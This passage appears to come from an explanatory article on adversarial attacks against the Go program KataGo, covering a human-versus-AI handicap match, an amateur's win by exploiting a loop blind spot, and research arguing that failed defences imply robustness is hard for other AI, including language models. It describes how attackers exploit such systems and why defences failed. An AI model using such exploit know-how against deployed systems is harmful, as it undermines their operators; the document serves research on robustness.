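Shin's plan was to avoid fighting and protect his lead. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that an unusual second move by KataGo made his month of preparation useless, and he resigned the first game after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes the decisive moment as a cut that split a large white group in the centre. KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations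 in its 20 seconds per move. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95%.

Before the match, Shin said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". That is true of ordinary play, where the best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap. But Pelrine, a strong amateur, had once given a KataGo bot nine stones and won with a loop.

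### Claims about AI outside Go

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a robust program. Go programs are much stronger than people, whereas image classifiers and language models often are not. An attacker can only make legal moves. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, a program also gives up nothing in principle by learning to resist its worst opponent. And the researchers knew from the start which attack they had to stop. Since three defences failed even here, they argue, robustness will probably be harder to achieve in AI for open-ended applications.

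This argument assumes that Go is typical in the ways that matter, but there are reasons to think that Go programs are unusually vulnerable. An attacker controls half the moves and has more than a hundred of them to lead the program into a position it has never seen. A single captured group can then decide the game, however well the program played before. The attacker can also practise against a frozen copy of the program for as long as its budget allows, whereas a company that runs a system for the public can limit how often an attacker queries it and can change the system when it notices an attack. Training by self-play may add to the vulnerability, since a program that learns from many kinds of people would meet a wider variety of behaviour.

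Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models, which don't learn mainly through self-play, also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. KataGo's developer changed the program after each published attack, and the next attack took far fewer resources than the original. An attacker may also have advantages other than a frozen opponent, since a user can type far more sentences into a chatbot than there are legal moves in Go.

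The evidence from Go most strongly supports a narrow claim, that very high average performance does not by itself prevent gross errors that a person would avoid. It does not show how often such errors occur in other kinds of systems. Tseng and colleagues recommend testing that directly as systems reach superhuman levels in other fields.

Researchers have also proposed ways to make Go programs more robust. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, so a program trained against a large and varied enough collection might become robust to all attacks, but producing that collection would require a method that uses much less compute. A program could also keep learning while it is being attacked. Another option is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that train against a whole population of opponents, or that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, as DeepMind did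 for the board game Stratego. A Go program trained this way would help to show whether self-play causes the blind spots, because its network could be the same as KataGo's and only the opponents would differ.
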